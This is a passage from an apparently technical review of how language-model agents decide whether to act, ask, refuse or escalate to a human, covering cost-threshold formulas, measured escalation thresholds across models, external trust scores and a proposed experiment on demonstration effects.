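For refusal, a more modest goal is to undo the effect of the demonstrations. The developer can run the same harmless and harmful requests with and without the demonstrations, then subtract the average change in the log-odds of refusing. This returns the model to roughly its original refusal rate, rather than a supposedly neutral one. It makes sense only if the original rate was acceptable and the change was similar across requests. If harmful requests shifted much more than harmless ones, a single correction would not fix both.

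The method also needs a usable probability of refusal. Models with a special refusal token provide one, but in reasoning models the decision to refuse can form long before the answer begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, they generated five reasoning texts and five answers from each text.

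Answers from the same reasoning text varied much less. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a reasoning text was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. As with other answers that follow reasoning, a correction at the start of the answer would usually come too late, so the developer would have to count refusals over many complete runs.

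## Escalating to a human

An agent can escalate a question to a human to settle instead of abstaining and leaving it open, but this takes up the person's time. Customer-service software already does this. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce pass a conversation to a member of staff, with its history or a summary.

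A developer can often estimate the cost of a human review and the cost of an error, then use a simple formula to calculate the threshold for escalating. The right threshold for refusing is harder to set because it depends on harms that are difficult to compare.

### When escalating is cheaper

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the formula in *Act or Escalate?*. A human review costs c_review, a wrong action costs c_error, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_error on average, while escalating always costs c_review. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

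c_review < (1 − p) × c_error

which is the same as

p < 1 − c_review / c_error

If an error costs four times as much as a review, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on some kind of case. Acting then costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 reviews on average, and escalating costs only 1, so the agent should escalate. But if the agent's confidence is 80%, the estimated cost of acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 reviews, and it acts.

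An agent that always overestimates its accuracy by ten points behaves as if the 75% threshold were 65%. It still handles cases below 65% or above 75% correctly, so the damage depends on how many cases fall in between, just as a label offset only matters for close calls. In log-odds, the threshold is ln(R − 1), where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review. The threshold is 1.1 when R is 4 and 2.2 when R is 10.

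Because the rule compares a probability with a cost, it needs statistical calibration, which contextual calibration doesn't provide.

The rule also treats the reviewer as always right. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the expected cost of escalating is c_review + (1 − q) × c_error, and the threshold falls to q − c_review / c_error. With a 90% accurate reviewer and an error that costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 65% instead of 75%. Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that experts' reliability changes over time with fatigue and cognitive biases. Their system uses an expert's recent results to decide when to defer, so it can hand over fewer cases when the expert is doing badly.

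The same arithmetic applies to asking the user a question. In a building game in *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. If asking always leads to the right structure, it earns 5 points, while a guess with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 on average, so asking is better when p is below 75%. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked one on almost every underspecified task. Asking is the better choice under that scoring, so frequent questions aren't necessarily a sign of bias.

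### The thresholds models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models make this choice, using records of human decisions. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Most prompts included an accuracy figure, such as a simple rule's 91% accuracy in predicting loan decisions for applicants with high credit scores. The model made its prediction in one turn and chose whether to implement it or escalate in the next.

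Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but overall escalation rates differed greatly between models. To summarise each model in one number, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%, which they call the implicit threshold. The last column below gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right, 1 / (1 − threshold).

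| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, so a straight line describes them only roughly.

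Size does not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but the larger GPT-5 model's was 38 points lower. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts didn't specify how bad a mistake would be relative to a handover. But a developer who switches models could get many more or far fewer handovers from the same prompt.

The researchers also estimated each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. They measured how often the model escalated when no accuracy was stated, then found the stated accuracy that would have produced the same rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that leaving out the accuracy changes only the model's implicit estimate, but missing information could also make a model more cautious in general.

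A small average error can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's estimated belief averaged 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but the belief ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loans to 27 points too high on one group of comments. Subtracting the average gap of two points would correct almost none of these errors.

### Stating the costs

In a second experiment, some prompts stated that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The researchers scored every decision against the 75% threshold and reported the percentage that were right:

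| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0 | 63.9 | 61.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 87.1 |

The scores without stated costs are hard to interpret because the models had no information about which threshold to apply. When the costs were stated, GPT-5-mini used them even with minimal reasoning, but Qwen used them only when it reasoned first. Without stated costs, reasoning made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its score barely changed.

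Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers used worked answers to train Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice in 98.3 to 100% of cases, depending on the task and how the costs were worded. It was right in every case on the film task, which was not part of the training.

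The training taught the model to apply a formula to a number in the prompt, not to judge its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the number, the model made one up, typically 75 to 85%. Its score fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to 48 to 68% at a ratio of 4, where small errors in the number matter more.

### Do examples affect escalation?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not vary demonstrations or their order, and no published study seems to have varied the share or order of "escalate" examples while keeping the cases fixed. Evidence on customer support, clarifying questions and content moderation is indirect or anecdotal.

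Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide to building a chatbot with Claude, recommends including at least four or five sample interactions in the prompt and provides five for an insurance company. The chatbot doesn't hand the customer to a human in any of them. The guide also suggests that the chatbot should typically handle 70 to 80% of enquiries alone, which leaves 20 to 30% for staff, so a representative set of five would include at least one handover. It is unknown whether adding one would change Claude's behaviour.

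The closest experiment is about clarifying questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous questions and let them ask a simulated user what the questions meant. Adding one sample dialogue to the prompt reduced the number of questions Qwen 3.5 Flash asked from 1.07 to 0.95 per conversation, and its success rate fell from 71.1% to 69.3%. If the model had copied the example, which included a clarifying question, it should have asked more. But the sample came with written warnings, which could have caused the change, and a single example can't show whether the share of examples for each choice, or their order, has an effect.

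Other parts of the context can affect how often models ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions, and even less often when the prompt included retrieved passages. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), an older Llama 2 model asked 276 questions with an ordinary prompt, and 303 and 327 with two prompts designed to make it reason. Instructions alone may not be enough, since the model in *CLAM* (2022) rarely asked for clarification even when the prompt told it to do so for ambiguous questions.

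One anecdote about moderation comes from the support forum of Discourse, a maker of discussion software. In *AI triage examples not sent properly?*, a user of Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a moderation agent that flagged every post and cited the text of its example as the reason. Another participant replied that the examples were in the wrong format. The agent seems to have mistaken the example for part of the post, which is a different problem from favouring the example's label.

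### More than two ways to be cautious

Real agents usually have more than two options, so a prompt that makes them more cautious may not make them escalate more. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five open models a choice between answering, asking for clarification, abstaining and escalating. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, such as a request to refill a prescription, and made ten versions of each. Some versions left out a fact or introduced a warning sign late.

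One prompt told the models to check for such problems and said that a missed escalation is worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed 32 to 97% of the required escalations. Qwen3.5-9B caught 68% with this prompt, up from 52% with a neutral one. Gemma-3-4B fell from 64% to 52% because it more often asked for clarification instead. One author, not a clinician, judged which answers were right, and the largest model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The result still shows why an experiment should record which cautious action a model takes.

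The models' stated confidence was little help in deciding when to escalate. It averaged 83 to 95% and was almost as high for wrong decisions as for right ones. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a confidence threshold for escalating, the best setting left every model's decisions unchanged.

They had more success with a separate program that searched the text for signs of danger, contradiction or missing information. It reduced missed escalations to 12–24%, but it also caused more unnecessary ones. When they replaced the program's trigger phrases with paraphrases, however, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", it missed all 30.

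### Trust scores outside the model

A developer can estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right and escalate when that estimate falls below a threshold, instead of asking the model whether to escalate. Separate systems for handovers date back to at least 2020, when *Time to Transfer* predicted customer service handovers from the conversation. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) used estimated confidence to decide which model to trust to evaluate a text.

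Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, developed such a score for content moderation. The inputs included the probabilities of the language model's possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had labelled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. They trained a simple statistical model on past decisions with known answers to turn these inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The system accepted decisions that scored above a cut-off and sent the others to a human.

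Discrimination is the chance that a right decision gets a higher score than a wrong one. On English texts, the trained score beat simpler measures, such as the probability of the top answer, for all seven models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised discrimination from 84% to 93% and reduced escalations from 331 to 148 out of about 900. On videos in 12 languages, it beat the simpler measures for only three of nine models.

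The reported savings are too large, because the cost formula appears to count each caught error twice. For GPT-4o-mini, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. Their figures imply that an error costs about $0.85 and a review $0.54, and that the system caught about 100 of 150 errors. The 50 missed errors and 148 reviews would then cost about $123, only slightly less than the $127.

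Reviews save little here because they cost 64% as much as errors. If an error cost as much as four reviews, the same decisions would cost the equivalent of 50 × 4 + 148 = 348 reviews, compared with 150 × 4 = 600 for trusting everything. By the rule above, a review here is worthwhile only when the model's answer has less than a 36% chance of being right. Bachar and colleagues instead tried a range of cut-offs on separate data and usually found the best one near 50%. Counting caught errors twice would favour a cut-off that is too high.

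### Handing work to a stronger agent

A small model can also escalate to a stronger one. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for doing this while the small model is still writing. At the end of the answer, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below

q − γ / L

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. This is the earlier rule for a fallible reviewer, and if the stronger model is never wrong, it becomes 1 − γ / L.

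Deciding whether to escalate is harder while the model is still writing its answer, because continuing uses computation but also provides more evidence about whether the answer will be right. In a simulation where each step used little computation, the best threshold for escalating stayed between 2% and 8% while the model was writing and jumped to 75% at the end.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks with two Qwen2.5-Coder models. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. A statistical model estimated the small model's chance of success from its uncertainty so far, and the task went to the large model if the estimate fell below a fixed threshold of 50%. This happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and raised accuracy to 74.7%.

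The combined system generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, because it abandoned answers that were likely to fail. It may still have used more computation, since each token from the larger model requires more. When the system waited for the small model to finish before deciding, reaching 75% accuracy took 41% more tokens than the small model alone.

No threshold can catch wrong answers that look right. When Shaikh made 30% of the wrong answers in the simulation look right, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often.

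Demonstrations can still influence an external check through the model's answers. Without an offset, the model gave the invented review "Fine, but I checked my watch twice" a 60% probability of "Negative". A check that escalates answers with a probability below 75% would send this review to a human. If demonstrations added an offset of 2 towards "Positive", the probability of "Positive" would be 83%, and the system would act on the wrong answer. Contextual calibration could help if it estimated the offset well, but the system would need to apply it before computing the trust score.

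Some systems use the model's answer even less directly. *LEASH* (2026) uses statistical scores, rather than a prompt, to determine when a computer-use agent hands over to a stronger one. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from a customer-service conversation can lead to a proposed handover, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. Rearranging examples can't directly change such a rule, though it may change the behaviour the rule responds to.

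### A direct test

An experiment on demonstrations could build on the prompts with stated accuracies, because changing one number changes the right decision. With a cost ratio of 4, the model should escalate a loan case with a stated accuracy of 65% and act on the same case at 85%. Researchers could therefore change a demonstration's label and keep it correct without rewriting anything else. The experiment would have five steps:

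1. Fix the instruction, the costs and a set of several hundred test cases, with stated accuracies from 55% to 95%.
2. Put eight solved cases in the prompt, and vary how many end in "escalate", for example one, four or seven.
3. With four of each, vary the order. Changing the numbers moves the labels without moving the texts, and shuffling the cases while resetting the numbers moves the texts without moving the labels.
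4. Run every prompt several times unchanged, and compare flips between pairs of orders with flips between pairs of identical runs.
5. Record the log-odds of "escalate" against "act", or count decisions over many runs if the model reasons first or the service returns only text.

The costs and accuracies already determine the right decision, so extra "escalate" examples are no reason to escalate more. Any consistent shift in decisions caused by those examples would be an error. It might not be an error in a prompt where the examples are the only guide to how cautious the developer wants the agent to be.

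As with refusals, if the examples changed the log-odds of escalating by the same amount in every case, that would suggest an offset. If they instead moved escalation rates from 10%, 50% and 90% to 5%, 50% and 95%, they would have made the model more sensitive to the stated accuracy.

Researchers could use a content-free case, with "N/A" in place of the details and the accuracy, to test whether contextual calibration can measure the offset. Escalating should score higher than acting on this case, because an agent choosing between two predictions with no information would be right only about half the time. That preference for escalating cancels out when researchers compare two sets of demonstrations. If using seven "escalate" examples instead of four raises the log-odds of escalating by 1 on both the content-free case and the real cases, the content-free case has measured the change correctly.

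Unlike refusal and tool calls, escalation also allows a case that is neutral by construction. At a stated accuracy of 75%, the expected loss from acting is 0.25 × 4 = 1 review, the same as from escalating, so the log-odds should be zero. Averaging the log-odds over many such cases would estimate the whole offset, including the part that comes from the instruction and the model itself. This works only if the model uses the stated accuracy as its own chance of being right.

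A second set of cases should come from real support conversations, where nobody states the accuracy and the agent can also ask a question. Researchers would then need a fixed definition of escalation. *SCOPE* (2026) provides one that counts transferring the customer to a person or opening a ticket for staff, but not asking a clarifying question or giving out a phone number.
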